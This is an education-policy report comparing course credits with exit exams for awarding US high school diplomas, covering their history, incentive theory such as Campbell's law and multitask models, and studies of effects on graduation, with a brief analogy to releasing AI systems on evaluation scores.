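# Course credits versus exit exams as ways to certify students, and what the evidence means for releasing AI systems on evaluation scores

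## How diplomas are awarded by credits and by exams

A high school diploma certifies that a student has completed secondary school. In the United States, each state sets its own conditions for granting one. The two main conditions a state can set are earning credits, which a school records each time a student passes a course, and passing an exit exam, an external test required for graduation regardless of the student's course record. States began adding exit exams in the late 1970s, and most of the states that had them have dropped them since about 2012.

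### The credit

The American course credit began as a condition for college teachers' pensions. In 1905 Andrew Carnegie gave $10 million for the retirement of college teachers. Sparks's *The High School Credit-Hour* (2022) relates that the trustees of the new Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching then found that no standard separated a college from a high school. The money also could not cover every college. The foundation therefore set conditions, which its report *The Carnegie Unit* lists: at least six full-time faculty, a four-year programme of study, and admission standards. Colleges had to require 14 units of high school work for admission. The National Center on Time & Learning's *Moving Beyond Now* quotes the trustees' definition of a unit as "a course of five periods weekly throughout an academic year". Colleges that wanted the pensions rewrote their entrance requirements,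 and high schools then rewrote their diploma requirements to match.

This became the Carnegie unit. One hour of instruction, five days a week for 24 weeks, adds up to 120 hours and earns one credit. Most public high schools still use the 120-hour standard, according to Education Week (2015), although classes now tend to run for less than an hour over 36 weeks. A typical student earns six or seven credits a year, or 24 to 28 over four years.

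To award diplomas by credits, a state sets how many a student needs in each subject. MassCore, the programme that Massachusetts recommends to its districts, is a fairly demanding example. It consists of physical education and 22 units: four each of English and mathematics, three each of laboratory science and history, two of a foreign language, one of the arts and five additional core courses. The Massachusetts K-12 Statewide Graduation Council, an advisory body, reported in June 2026 that among the other 49 states and the District of Columbia, 45 require four years of English but only 20 require four years of mathematics.

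The state sets which subjects students must take and for how many years, but in every state the school or district decides whether a student has passed, according to the *Summary of State Graduation Requirements* (2025) from FairTest, an advocacy group that opposes exit exams. Districts can set very different standards. For example, *Ready or Not?* (2026), a brief from the Voices for Academic Equity Coalition, which campaigns for a common state standard, reviewed the rules that Massachusetts districts had reported to the state and found pass marks from 50% to 70%. Boston set its threshold at a D-minus, and a fifth of districts stated no threshold. A student who fails a course can usually recover the credit through summer school, a retake or some other demonstration of learning, on terms the district sets.

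A credit therefore certifies a certain amount of teaching and a local judgment that the student did well enough. Critics have objected for decades that people read more into it. Sparks cites a 1961 article by Sydney Besvinick, a professor at the University of Miami, who complained that schools were using a measure of exposure to content as a measure of the quality of learning. The Carnegie Foundation's own two-year study, Silva, White and Toch's *The Carnegie Unit* (2015), called the unit "a crude proxy for student learning" but defended it as an opportunity-to-learn standard, meaning an assurance that students at least get the teaching. Since 2022 the foundation has been trying to replace the unit, which it created, and its *What Is the Carnegie Unit?* describes time in class as an increasingly inadequate indicator.

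### The exit exam

When a state requires an exit exam, the school no longer decides alone who earns a diploma. The state chooses the test and sets the cut score, the minimum needed to pass. Wherever the cut score is set, some students will score just below it. The 74's *High School Exit Exams Dwindle to About Half a Dozen States* describes a Massachusetts boy with ADHD who passed the state's science and mathematics tests but fell one point short in English.

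Three other testing terms recur in this report. A test's domain is all the knowledge it is meant to support conclusions about. No test covers its whole domain. A mathematics exam samples years of algebra and geometry with a few dozen questions, so the score is informative only to the extent that those questions represent the rest. Stakes are the consequences attached to a score, and they can differ between students and schools. A test may decide a student's diploma, a school's public rating, both or neither. High stakes give students and teachers a reason to raise scores, whether or not students learn more. To check whether higher scores reflect learning, researchers look at results from an audit test, which is a second, low-stakes test of the same domain. In the United States this is usually the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government gives to samples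 of students who never receive individual results.

The first exit exams were minimum competency tests, which covered basic skills. Florida's state board mandated one in 1977, and John Papay, an education researcher at Brown University, told The 74 that the tests of the 1980s were about ensuring "the bare minimum of skills". Comprehensive tests followed, tied to the academic standards that states had begun to publish. The Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS) tested English, mathematics and science in grade 10, at about age 15 or 16, and Ohio's Graduation Tests also tested writing and social studies.

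End-of-course exams have lasted better than other forms. Each one tests a single course when the student finishes it. Texas has five, covering two years of English, first-year algebra, biology and US history. New York's century-old Regents exams also test one subject at a time. These exams check a credit fairly directly, because the school and the state are judging the same course. But they are not always exit exams. FairTest lists six states, including Georgia and Tennessee, where students must take end-of-course exams but don't have to pass them. In some of these states, the result counts for a fixed share of the course grade, and the school still decides whether the student passed.

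Students who fail an exit exam once can usually still earn a diploma. Massachusetts students could retake the MCAS in grades 11 and 12, and those who still fell short could appeal. *States' Assessment Requirements for High School Graduation* (2016), a survey by the nonpartisan research organisation WestEd, lists many other alternatives. Florida accepted scores from the SAT and ACT, the college admission tests, in place of its own. In Texas, a graduation committee could approve a diploma for an individual student who had not passed every exam. New Jersey considered portfolios of work on appeal, and Pennsylvania offered a project to students who had failed twice. A first-attempt failure rate therefore overstates how many students an exam ultimately keeps from graduating.

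In much of Europe and Asia, a leaving exam is an ordinary part of finishing school, such as the baccalauréat in France, the Abitur in Germany and the Class 12 board exams in India. Most advanced countries give high-stakes tests at more than one level of schooling and vary them by pathway, according to Richard Phelps, whose remark appears in My Backyard News' *Study Urges New K–12 Accountability Framework Following End of MCAS Graduation Requirement* (2026). Phelps wrote the study, which covers Massachusetts and recommends more exams, for the Pioneer Institute.

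### Rise and decline in the United States

At the peak, about half the states had an exit exam. FairTest's *Graduation Test Update* (2025) gives a peak of 27, but this includes states that had only planned a test. K-12 Dive, a trade news site, cites the federal education statistics office for counts of 24 states in the 2013–14 school year and 14 by 2017. Schwartz's *States Have Soured on the High School Exit Exam* (2023) reports 13 in 2019 and eight at the start of 2023. FairTest counts six for the class of 2026: Florida, Louisiana, New Jersey, Ohio, Texas and Virginia.

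These totals are less reliable than they look. The count of six leaves out New York, which is phasing out its rule but still applied it to the class of 2026. New Jersey and Ohio are on FairTest's 2026 list but were missing from its 2023 list. WestEd's count of 24 for 2015–16 includes the US Virgin Islands and several states whose only test was in civics. The Massachusetts council, using another definition, found seven states that required students to show mastery on end-of-course exams and four with a separate exit exam. Florida is in both groups, so the total is ten states. Ohio is not included because students there have other options. The trend is the same under any of these definitions.

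The pandemic sped up the move away from exit exams. Many places suspended their exams while schools were closed, and some never brought them back. Alaska, Arizona, California, Georgia, Nevada, South Carolina and Texas have also granted diplomas retroactively to former students who had failed the exam.

In November 2024, Massachusetts voters approved Question 2 by 59% to 41%, ending the requirement that students pass the MCAS to graduate. The requirement had been in place since 2003, and the change took effect with the class of 2025. State law still requires mastery of English, mathematics and science, but students now show it by completing coursework that their district certifies. The council describes the resulting standard as "limited and uneven".

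The council's June 2026 proposals would bring back a good deal of state control. The proposed requirements include college-preparatory coursework, end-of-course exams, a plan for life after school, and a capstone project or portfolio, according to Drysdale's *Council urges long runway to introduce new graduation standards* (2026). The state would write and score the exams. How much they would count is undecided, partly because people told the council that no test result should block a diploma by itself. None of this is in force, and the legislature would have to act first, according to the council's *K-12 Statewide Graduation Requirements Final Recommendations* (2026). Two classes graduated without a uniform state requirement before the proposals appeared, the Daily Hampshire Gazette (2026) reported. On 1 December 2026, advocates were still urging lawmakers to make the exams count towards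 grades, according to NewBostonPost's *Massachusetts Needs Statewide Academic Standards* (2026).

New York is ending its exam requirement through administrative action. On 14 September 2026 its Board of Regents, which sets the state's graduation standards, voted to proceed with ending the requirement from the 2027–28 school year. Current seniors will be the last class under the old rule (Zimmerman, *NY is moving beyond Regents exams*, 2026). Formal regulations are due in February 2027 and a final vote in June, but officials had not yet said which assessments younger students would take instead. At the same meeting, the board's vice chancellor, Judith Chin, asked how the state would make sure that local assessments were reliable (Mongelli, *NYS gets greenlight to start phasing out Regents high school graduation requirement*, 2026).

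New York will keep giving the Regents exams for now. Federal law requires states to test high school students, so most of the state's students must still take exams or approved alternatives in four subjects, as Heyward explained in *NY students will still have to take Regents exams* (2026). Massachusetts tenth graders also still take the MCAS. Both states are keeping their tests but dropping the requirement that students pass them to graduate.

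Virginia, one of the six on the list, also revised its graduation rules in 2026. The changes include more options for core courses and new exemptions from first-aid training (Mangrum, *The state has made some changes to high school graduation requirements*, 2026).

FairTest counts 47 states that require students to pass a set number of courses to graduate, and the Massachusetts council lists the exceptions as Colorado, Pennsylvania and Vermont. For the class of 2026, passing courses is the only substantive requirement in 31 states, although ten of those also require a civics exam.

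### What each side argued

Supporters of exit exams worry that a school's own judgment is not enough to certify a student. Jill Norton, an education policy adviser in Massachusetts whose son has dyslexia and ADHD, told The 74 that the state's MCAS exam had given him a reason to work hard and that without it children like him would "just be passed along". Business leaders in the state said that without the exam they would have no guarantee that an applicant with a diploma had basic skills. The Voices for Academic Equity Coalition compares the present arrangement to a paediatrician who designs the thermometer, decides what counts as a healthy temperature and takes the reading, with no outside check.

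Shelley Scruggs, whose son missed passing by one point and attends the same school as Norton's, took the other side in the Massachusetts campaign. She asked how a young person who had gone to school every day and passed every class was supposed to start working life without a diploma. FairTest argues more generally that every test has measurement error, so some students who know the subject will fail, and that retakes only partly fix this. It also argues that teachers spend less time on whatever the exam leaves out, and that four years of grades give a truer picture than a test score. Opponents also pointed to research linking the exams to dropping out.

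Opponents and supporters of exit exams both appeal to fairness. Opponents see a barrier in the results for the Massachusetts class of 2015, in which, by FairTest's figures, 92% of white students passed all three exams, against 76% of Black students, 71% of Latino students and 41% of those still learning English. EdTrust-New York, an advocacy group, fears that dropping the Regents requirement will let standards diverge between districts and harm students of colour and students from poor families. The pass rates don't show which side is right, because such gaps would appear if the test blocked capable students, but also if schools had taught the groups with lower pass rates less. If unequal teaching is the cause, removing the exam would mainly make the problem harder to see.

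### Credits alone against credits plus an exam

For the ordinary diploma, the comparison is between credits alone and credits plus an exam. Hardly any state has had to choose between courses and tests, though the public argument often sounds as if they have. The six states that FairTest lists as having exit exams all require courses too, so students there must pass both their courses and the state's exam. The closest thing in the US to an exam-only route is the GED, a set of tests that people who left school early can take to earn an equivalency certificate.

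When an exam is added to credit requirements, students who lack the credits still can't graduate by passing it. If students and teachers behaved exactly as before, the exam's only direct effect would be fewer diplomas. Any benefit has to come from people working differently because of the exam, or from employers and colleges trusting the diploma more.

A company deciding whether to release an AI system, or a government overseeing it, faces a similar choice. It can rely on evidence about how the developers built and checked the system, which is something like a transcript. It can also rely on the system's scores on pre-release tests, which are closer to an exit exam. These tests also sample a very large domain, since users will ask for things that no tester tried. Once release depends on the scores, the developer has a stake in them.

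## What theory predicts about each design

An exit exam is meant to change how teachers and students work, but some of the changes may be unwelcome. Teachers may focus on whatever the exam covers, and weaker students may give up. The risk with credits is that the school that teaches a course also decides who passes it.

### Campbell's law

The best-known prediction concerns official statistics in general. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell 1976, reprinted as Campbell 2011), the social psychologist Donald Campbell argued that as people rely more heavily on a statistic to make decisions, they come under more pressure to corrupt it. The statistic also becomes more likely to "distort and corrupt" the work it was supposed to track. He called these "pessimistic laws", and they are two separate claims. The number becomes less accurate, which for an exam would mean inflated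 scores, and the work it measures gets worse, which would mean poorer teaching.

Campbell wrote about evaluating government programmes and used schools as one of many examples. People in Chicago trusted the census more than the vote, although officials took far more precautions to protect the vote. Campbell thought this trust was justified, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while the census had until recently decided very little. Soviet nail factories made the largest nails when their targets were set by weight and the smallest when they were set by number.

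Campbell's school example came from Texarkana, where private contractors taught struggling pupils and earned more when the pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell still thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators when teachers aimed at general competence, but he thought they lost this value once scores became the goal.

Campbell described his evidence as mostly anecdotal, and his law does not specify the size of the distortion. He also proposed remedies, including using several imperfect indicators together and bringing in outside evaluators, like the one who uncovered the problem in Texarkana. The Fordham Institute, an education think tank, has complained that opponents of testing quote the law and leave out the remedies. It cites Daniel Koretz, a testing researcher, who regards incomplete measurement as a primary cause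 of the distortion. An economic model shows why incomplete measurement matters.

### Effort on tested and untested work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses the dispute over paying teachers by test scores as a leading example. In a simple version of its model, a teacher spends *t* hours a week on material that the test covers and *u* hours on everything else, such as encouraging curiosity or practising spoken communication. The teacher's cost, C(*t* + *u*), depends only on the total hours. Up to some number of hours, the teacher enjoys the work and needs no extra reward. Beyond that, each additional hour is harder than the last. The teacher is paid *w* + *bt*, where *w* is a fixed wage and *b* is a bonus for each hour's worth of tested results.

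If the teacher moves one hour from untested to tested work, total hours stay the same, so the work is just as demanding, but pay rises by *b*. The same is true of every further hour. Any bonus above zero, however small, therefore leads the teacher to drop all untested work (*u* = 0).

Suppose the teacher would willingly work 40 hours for a fixed wage, spending 25 on tested material and 15 on everything else. A bonus might lengthen the week to 48 hours, all of them on tested material. The school would gain 23 hours of tested work and lose all 15 hours of untested work. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if the untested work is essential, the best contract has no bonus. This explains why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when it can measure part of the job well.

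Few real teachers would drop all untested work, and the model also covers the case in which an hour of tested work displaces only some of it. If the test has no measurement error, the best bonus is the value of one more tested hour minus the value of the untested work it displaces. For example, if a tested hour is worth 10, an untested hour is worth 8, and each added tested hour displaces half an untested hour, the best bonus is 10 − 4 = 6. But tested work can also make untested work easier, as when reading practice helps students write essays. Then the best bonus is more than 10. Supporters and opponents of exams could agree on this model and still disagree about how much tested work displaces untested work.

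An exit exam puts the stakes mainly on students. In the United States, students must also pass their courses, which still gives them a reason to learn untested material. Theory therefore predicts that under an exit exam they will work less on that material but not abandon it. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the job, so that one teacher handles easily measured basic skills and another handles higher-order thinking. Strong incentives for the first teacher would then take no time from the teaching of higher-order thinking.

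### A test that always covers the same skills

The same problem can arise within a single subject. Suppose a mathematics course covers 100 equally important skills, and the exam always tests the same 40. At first, students have mastered half the material in each skill. Teachers then shift time from the other 60 skills to the 40 that are tested.

| | Share of the course | Mastery before | Mastery after |
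|---|---|---|---|
| Tested skills | 40% | 50% | 75% |
| Untested skills | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Exam score | | 50% | 75% |
| True mastery of the course | 100% | 50% | 54% |

True mastery after the change is 0.4 × 75 + 0.6 × 40 = 54. The score rose by 25 points and mastery by 4, so 21 points of the gain are score inflation. Nobody cheated, and students know the tested skills better than before. The error comes from treating those skills as a fair sample of the other 60.

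Writing the exam to match the state's curriculum would not fix this, since all 100 skills may be in the curriculum. Koretz (2005) makes this point in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, arguing that such alignment is not enough to protect a test from inflation.

Unpredictable questions would remove the incentive. Suppose the state draws 40 of the 100 skills at random each year, and teachers don't know which. The expected exam score is then the average mastery of all 100 skills. The lopsided teaching in the table would raise the expected score by only 4 points, the same as the rise in true mastery. Moving an hour of teaching from one skill to another would raise the expected score only if students gained more on the second skill than they lost on the first.

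Teachers would usually do better still by spreading their time evenly across skills, because the first hours spent on a skill tend to teach more than later ones. Spreading time evenly also protects them from an unlucky draw of skills on the exam. With the lopsided pattern, the score would typically be about 2 points above or below 54, depending on which skills were drawn. If students had mastered every skill equally well, the draw would not affect the score.

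Teachers who see the same 40 skills on several past papers can predict the next paper even if its questions stay secret. The Fordham Institute argues that state tests had become predictable because they covered the same narrow part of the standards every year, often the part easiest to assess. Random sampling also doesn't help with skills that no written exam can test.

### Paying teachers by rank

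Testing agencies usually repeat some questions from one year's state exam in the next so that they can put both years' scores on one scale, a process known as equating. Without a common scale, a lower average could reflect a harder exam rather than less learning. Barlevy and Neal (2011), in *Pay for Percentile*, point out that these repeated questions also make coaching worthwhile.

In theory, a teacher who wants high scores will coach students if an hour of coaching raises scores more than an hour of ordinary teaching does. Suppose an hour of teaching adds 1 unit to both a student's knowledge and their score. An hour of coaching, such as memorising answers to old questions, adds less knowledge, say 0.3 units, and raises the score by the same amount. It also raises the score without adding knowledge, and this second effect grows with the share of repeated questions. If the second effect is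 worth 0.9 units, coaching raises the score by 1.2 units in total, which makes it the better choice for this teacher. If a completely new exam cuts the second effect to 0.4 units, coaching raises the score by only 0.7 units, so the teacher does better to teach.

Pay for percentile is a bonus scheme for teachers that can use a completely new exam every year. The education authority first groups each student with others who started the year at the same level in similar classrooms. After the exam, it calculates what percentage of that group the student outscored. It then pays each teacher a bonus proportional to the sum of their students' percentiles. Because only the order of the students matters, the authority never has to compare this year's scores with last year's. Teachers also gain nothing by lobbying for an easier exam or a more generous scale, because the bonus fund is fixed.

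Under the model's assumptions, the scheme leads teachers to put in the socially best amount of effort for every student. It has limits, most of which Barlevy and Neal acknowledge. It does nothing about outright cheating or skills the exam leaves out. Teachers who privately know they are more or less talented than their rivals will put in too little effort. Competition within a school could discourage teachers from helping each other. The scheme also depends on fair comparisons, which are easiest in a whole state or a very large district.

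Ranks also cannot show whether students as a whole are learning more than they did ten years ago. Barlevy and Neal propose measuring that with a separate no-stakes test given to random samples of schools, much like the existing NAEP. They read Campbell's law as a warning against using one measure for two purposes.

The scheme is hard to adapt to diplomas. A state that awarded diplomas by rank would fail the same share of students every year, even if they all learned more. For a diploma to certify a fixed level of knowledge, the state has to keep its exams comparable, which brings back the pressure to repeat questions.

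### Cut scores and retakes

Even on a perfectly unpredictable exam, some students score below their ability because they slept badly, and others score above it because they guessed well. An exam's reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between students. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.90. The typical error in one student's score, called the standard error of measurement, is then 10 × √(1 − 0.90), or about 3.2 points.

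Suppose a student's true level is 2 points below the cut score. To pass, she needs at least 2 points of good luck, which is about 0.63 standard errors. If the errors follow a normal curve, this happens about 26% of the time. If she has five attempts and her luck on each is independent, she has about a 22% chance of failing all five (0.74 to the fifth power), and so about a 78% chance of passing at least once.

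A student who is truly 2 points above the cut score also has a 26% chance of getting the wrong result on his first attempt, but only about a one in 800 chance of failing five times in a row. Under these assumptions, retakes almost eliminate unfair failures but allow many more undeserved passes. Allowing five attempts is roughly like lowering the cut score by 3.6 points, because a student that far below the original cut has an even chance of passing at least once.

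Real retakes are not fully independent. A student who panics in exams or reads English slowly has the same disadvantage each time. An exam that keeps testing the same skills will also keep producing misleading scores for students who are strong in other skills. If the whole error repeated at every attempt, the student 2 points below the cut would have only a 26% chance of passing after five tries, and the student 2 points above it would have a 26% chance of never passing. FairTest's complaint that retakes only partly fix measurement error is correct to the extent that errors persist.

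Students also study between attempts, so many later passes reflect real learning. Others stop retaking the exam after one or two failures. The eventual pass rate therefore cannot be used to determine how many students passed by luck.

### Who works harder when the bar rises

The height of the cut score also affects effort. *A Simple Model of Educational Standards* (Costrell, 1994) considers students who are not going to college and employers who see only whether an applicant has a diploma. These students gain nothing by exceeding the standard or by narrowly missing it, so they do just enough to pass or give up. When the standard rises, those who still aim for it work harder, but some who would have met the old standard give up.

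Whether to raise the standard depends on the size of these two effects. Suppose a small increase makes 880 graduates each 1 unit more productive, while 20 other students give up and each lose 30 units. The net gain is 880 − 600 = 280 units. If 40 students gave up and 860 remained, there would be a net loss of 1,200 − 860 = 340 units. Costrell finds that policymakers who care more about equality will choose a lower standard, because the losses fall on the students who end up with the lowest incomes. Even with some luck in the exam, a student's effort still increases with the standard up to a point and then collapses.

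Betts and Costrell (2000), in *Incentives and Equity Under Standards-Based Reform*, describe how a higher standard affects different students in a class. Suppose 10% of students fail, and the state raises the bar to a level that 20% would miss if nobody changed their behaviour. Students near the 20th percentile need only a little more work to pass, so many of them will do it. Students just above the 10th percentile used to pass narrowly and now need to improve much more, so they are the most likely to give up. Some students between these groups will work and learn as much as before, but will now fail. Those at the bottom would have failed anyway, and those well above the new bar have no reason to change. The failure rate should therefore rise, but to less than 20%, and some students will learn less than they did under the old standard.

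Betts (1998) argues in *The Impact of Educational Standards on the Level and Distribution of Earnings* that a higher graduation standard may even benefit the students at the bottom. The argument depends on how employers set wages. Suppose ten people have productivity from 1 to 10, and employers pay each person the average for their group. If everyone at 3 or above graduates, graduates earn 6.5 and non-graduates earn 1.5. If the bar rises to 5, graduates earn 7.5 and non-graduates earn 2.5. Wages rise in both groups, although nobody's productivity has changed. But the two people at 3 and 4 no longer graduate, and their pay falls from 6.5 to 2.5.

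Betts concludes that a policymaker who cares about equality might want a higher standard than one who cares only about total income, which is the opposite of Costrell's result. The results differ because Costrell assumes that everyone without a diploma has the same low productivity, so a higher standard cannot raise their wages. Betts allows their abilities to differ, so their average rises when a higher standard moves more capable people into the group.

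Both results depend on employers paying little attention to anything except the diploma. Betts and Costrell think more detailed credentials would help many students. A high scorer could show more than a pass, and a student who could never pass would still have some achievement to show. But students who now work harder in order to pass might settle for a lower credential.

### When the school certifies its own students

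Costrell shows why districts that set their own standards, as they do under a credit system, tend to set them too low. Employers cannot easily tell one district's diploma from another's, so they pay graduates partly according to average productivity across districts. Suppose 60% of a graduate's wage depends on that average. If one district raises its standard and makes its graduates 10 units more productive, their wages rise by only about 4. Because the reward is so small, more of its students give up. When identical districts all reason this way, they end up with lower standards than they would have chosen together.

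Districts differ, so a single state standard might be too low for the strongest ones. Betts and Costrell therefore favour a state minimum that districts can exceed. Combining credits with an exit exam fits this design, at least in the subjects the exam covers.

The districts in this model at least apply the standards they announce. A school that awards credits has a more direct conflict of interest if the state judges it on its graduation rate. Suppose a student is about to fail a required course. The school can give him enough extra teaching to learn the material, at a cost of *c*, or it can pass him anyway, which does the school no harm unless someone finds out. If the chance of discovery is *p* and the resulting damage is *d*, the expected damage from passing him anyway is *pd*. A school that cares only about its graduation rate will choose the extra teaching only when *c* is less than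 *pd*. If nobody outside the school checks, *p* is zero and the school will never choose the extra teaching.

Campbell described a similar problem in police departments judged by the share of crimes they solved. The police produced this figure themselves, just as schools award the credits by which they are judged. Officers could raise it by failing to record complaints, which was hard to detect because no one else kept a record. In some plea bargains, burglars received lighter sentences for confessing to more unsolved crimes, probably including some they had not committed.

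Most teachers care about more than the graduation rate. They may refuse to pass a student who has learned nothing, and the teacher of the next course will notice if they pass one. So the argument predicts pressure on standards, which could be weak or strong depending on who checks. State exams can face this pressure too. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 made states judge schools by test results but let each state choose its own tests and cut scores. Barlevy and Neal cite a large literature which suggests that political pressure compromised the cut scores in many states.

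Credits have an advantage over a predictable exam. A teacher can base a grade on a year of essays, experiments and class discussion, so students cannot pass by preparing for the same 40 skills. But the grade is much harder for outsiders to check. Adding an exam provides a check only in the subjects it covers. In a state that tests only English and mathematics, a school could still give history credit to a student who had learned almost no history.

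## What happened when exit exams were added, removed or narrowly failed

The effect of an exit exam depends on how many students work harder to pass it and how many give up. We cannot work out either number from theory alone, but American states introduced exit exams in different years, which can help researchers estimate the effect.

States with many struggling students are more likely to adopt an exit exam, and their graduation rates would probably be low anyway, so comparing them directly with states that have no exam would be misleading. Many researchers therefore compare changes in graduation rates, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose graduation rises from 80% to 81% in a state that introduces an exam, and from 85% to 88% over the same years in states without one. If both rates would otherwise have risen by the same amount, the exam left the state's rate 2 percentage points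 lower than it would have been.

### Comparing states before and after an exam

Warren, Jenkins and Kulick (2006) applied this approach to state records from 1975 to 2002. For each state and year, they divided the number of students who finished high school by the number in ninth grade three years earlier, adjusting for families that moved between states. Completion rates were about 0.8 percentage points lower with an exit exam, and about 2.1 points lower with a harder one. The drops were larger in states with more poverty and more ethnic minority students. More teenagers also took the GED when their state had an exit exam.

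Counts like these miss students who finish late. Dee and Jacob (2006), in *Do High School Exit Exams Influence Educational Attainment or Labor Market Performance?*, avoided most of that problem by using the 2000 census, in which adults reported their own education. Their sample included 2.9 million people who had turned 18 between 1980 and 1998. They assumed each person had faced the graduation rules of their birth state, but some had moved as children, which makes the estimated effects too small. The census also counts a GED as finishing high school, so the estimates miss diplomas lost by students who failed the exam and then earned a GED.

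Dee and Jacob at first found no significant effect of exit exams on high school completion. They then tested their method by adding the number of prisoners each state had executed in the year a person turned 18. Executions should not influence whether teenagers finish school, but they predicted graduation, so some other change in those states was probably distorting the comparison. When Dee and Jacob allowed each of nine regions its own trend over time, executions no longer predicted graduation. The new estimates showed that exams of basic skills reduced high school completion by 0.5 percentage points and exams of high school material reduced it by 0.7 points. These effects call for some caution because they emerged only after the adjustment, although the researchers had a good reason to make it.

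Completion fell more among Black students. Among Black men, basic-skills exams reduced completion by 1.8 points and harder exams by 1.3 points. Among Black women, only the harder exams had a clear effect, a reduction of 2.1 points. Completion also fell among white men, but not among white women. The estimates for Hispanic students suggested higher completion but were too imprecise to rely on. The estimates for harder exams also rest on little evidence, because only 5% of the state-year combinations in the data had one.

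Dee and Jacob also compared school districts in Minnesota. After the state introduced an exit exam, dropout rates rose in urban and high-poverty districts, mostly among students in their final year, and fell in suburban and low-poverty districts, mostly in grades 10 and 11. Much of this change would cancel out in a statewide average. Models of standards predict roughly these opposite effects, with some students working harder and others giving up.

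*The Effect of High School Exit Exams on Graduation* (Baker and Lang, 2013) extended the comparison to people who reached graduation age between 1977 and 2001. By 2001, 18 states had an exit exam. In their data, basic-skills exams had almost no effect on graduation, while exams of high school material reduced the graduation rate by about one percentage point. In the one dataset of their two that distinguished diplomas from GEDs, GEDs replaced about half of the lost diplomas.

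The damage might be temporary if schools learn to prepare students for a harder test. Some of Baker and Lang's results fit this idea. After they allowed for separate trends in each state, a harder exam reduced completion by 1.2 or 1.3 points where the state had never had an exit exam, but had no clear effect where it replaced a basic-skills exam. Their data could not settle whether the damage fades, because the loss shrank in the exam's second year in one dataset but was still large after four years or more in the other.

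Baker and Lang's most worrying result is that harder exams went with an increase of about 0.2 percentage points in the share of people who were incarcerated. The average share was about 1.6%, so it rose by roughly one-eighth. This seems too large to come only from a one-point fall in graduation, unless the students who lost diplomas were already at very high risk. The same pattern would appear if states toughened their graduation rules and criminal sentences in the same years. When Baker and Lang allowed for state trends, the estimate stayed about the same size but was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard. The result is a reason to investigate further, but it does not establish that exit exams increase incarceration.

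Baker and Lang found that exit exams had no consistent effect on employment or wages. They point out that a one-percentage-point change in the graduation rate is too small to move a state's average wage noticeably. But if the exams had made most students much more capable, wages should have risen, and the data show no sign of a rise.

Requiring more courses can also keep some students from earning a diploma. Plunk (2014), in *Intended and Unintended Effects of State-Mandated High School Science and Mathematics Course*, found dropout rates of 11.4% among students who had to take six mathematics and science courses, compared with 8.6% among students whose states required none. Dee and Jacob found no overall effect of course requirements on completion, probably in part because their strictest category required only four mathematics and science courses. Demanding course requirements may therefore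 keep as many students from graduating as an exam does, but the studies measured dropping out in different ways, so their figures can't safely be compared directly.

All these comparisons between states share a weakness, because states rarely introduce an exam without making other changes at the same time. Education Week (2024) notes that Massachusetts introduced its exam along with new academic standards and large increases in school funding. The state then rose to the top of national rankings, and supporters of the exam give it part of the credit. Difference-in-differences cannot separate the exam's effect from the effect of the funding. The method can also make an exam look worse than it is, if a state adopts it just as its schools are declining.

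Even the label "harder exam" is uncertain. Researchers usually judge an exam's difficulty by the grade in which schools teach the material, but a state can make a test of advanced material easy to pass by lowering the cut score. Several states lowered theirs when failure rates became politically unacceptable. Dee and Jacob also concluded that Warren and colleagues had classified the Florida and Louisiana exams as difficult several years too early.

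### Students who narrowly failed

Another method, regression discontinuity, compares students in the same state who scored just above and just below the passing score. On an exam where 20 points is a pass, students who score 19 and students who score 20 know almost the same amount, and luck could easily have reversed their scores. If the students with 20 are more likely to graduate, passing is probably the reason. Statewide reforms cannot distort the comparison, because both groups experienced them.

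Martorell (2005), in *Do High School Graduation Exams Matter?*, used this method in Texas. The students he followed took tests of reading, mathematics and writing in the early 1990s and had to pass all three. Barely half passed on the first attempt, but they had between five and eight chances before graduation, depending on the year. Martorell found that students who barely failed in grade 10 or 11 were no more likely to drop out early than students who barely passed, although opponents of exams had warned that an early failure would discourage students into leaving school.

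The exam did matter at the end of high school. Martorell estimates that between 1.1% and 1.4% of Texas students subject to the requirement could not graduate because they never passed. Some earned a GED instead, but many ended up with neither credential. He also found that barely failing the last test before graduation lowered enrolment in Texas public colleges by nearly 6 percentage points, from about 38%. The students who did not enrol as a result would probably not have finished college, since failing had no effect on the number who earned a college credential. On average, they lost about 1.3 years of college courses.

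Results from Massachusetts were less reassuring about early failures. Papay, Murnane and Willett studied the class of 2006 in *The Consequences of MCAS Exit Examinations for Struggling Low-Income Urban Students*. For low-income students in urban schools, barely passing the grade 10 mathematics exam increased the chance of graduating on time by 8 percentage points. It had no effect on other students near the cut score.

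The same team later followed a much larger group for nine years in *On the Threshold* (Papay, Mantil and Murnane, 2022), which used the records of 348,306 students who first took the exam between 2003 and 2007. The comparison depends mainly on the roughly 7% who scored within two points of the mathematics cut score. Barely passing increased high school graduation by 3.3 percentage points for low-income students, about 70% of whom graduated. It had no effect on graduation for students from better-off families, but it made them 2.1 percentage points more likely to finish a four-year college degree, which about 13% of them did.

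Barely failing did not reduce high school graduation in the better-off group, so being denied a diploma cannot explain the college result. Passing or failing must itself have changed what students or schools did next. Passing may have encouraged students to aim higher, or schools may have put students who failed into remedial classes while those who passed took college-preparatory courses. Papay and colleagues favour the first explanation because the effects were concentrated among students who had failed the state's grade 8 mathematics test and so probably expected to fail again.

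For low-income students, the exam may have acted more as a simple barrier. Of the just over 8,600 who barely failed on the first attempt, 223 (about 2.6%) completed every local requirement but never passed the exam. That share is close to the 3.3-point gap in graduation. Students who had failed in grade 8 were also more likely to keep failing in high school, so the evidence for encouragement is less decisive in this group.

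Dongshu Ou also found that barely passing increased graduation in New Jersey, while a study in California found little effect, as in Texas. The effect may have differed between states partly because failing was more common in some than in others. In Texas, nearly half of students failed at first, and most had friends who had failed too. In Massachusetts, only about 13% failed mathematics, so a student there might reasonably take failure as a worse sign. Schools also differed in how much they helped students who had to retake the exam.

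None of these studies measures the effect of having an exit exam. Suppose that without an exam, 70% of students of a certain ability would graduate. If an exam leads them all to study more, graduation might rise to 73% for those who barely fail and 76% for those who barely pass. If it discourages many of them, the figures might be 63% and 66%. Regression discontinuity would show a 3-point benefit from passing in both cases, even though the exam raised graduation for both groups in the first case and lowered it for both in the second. Papay and colleagues say that they did not study the overall impact of exams and that it may be positive for many students.

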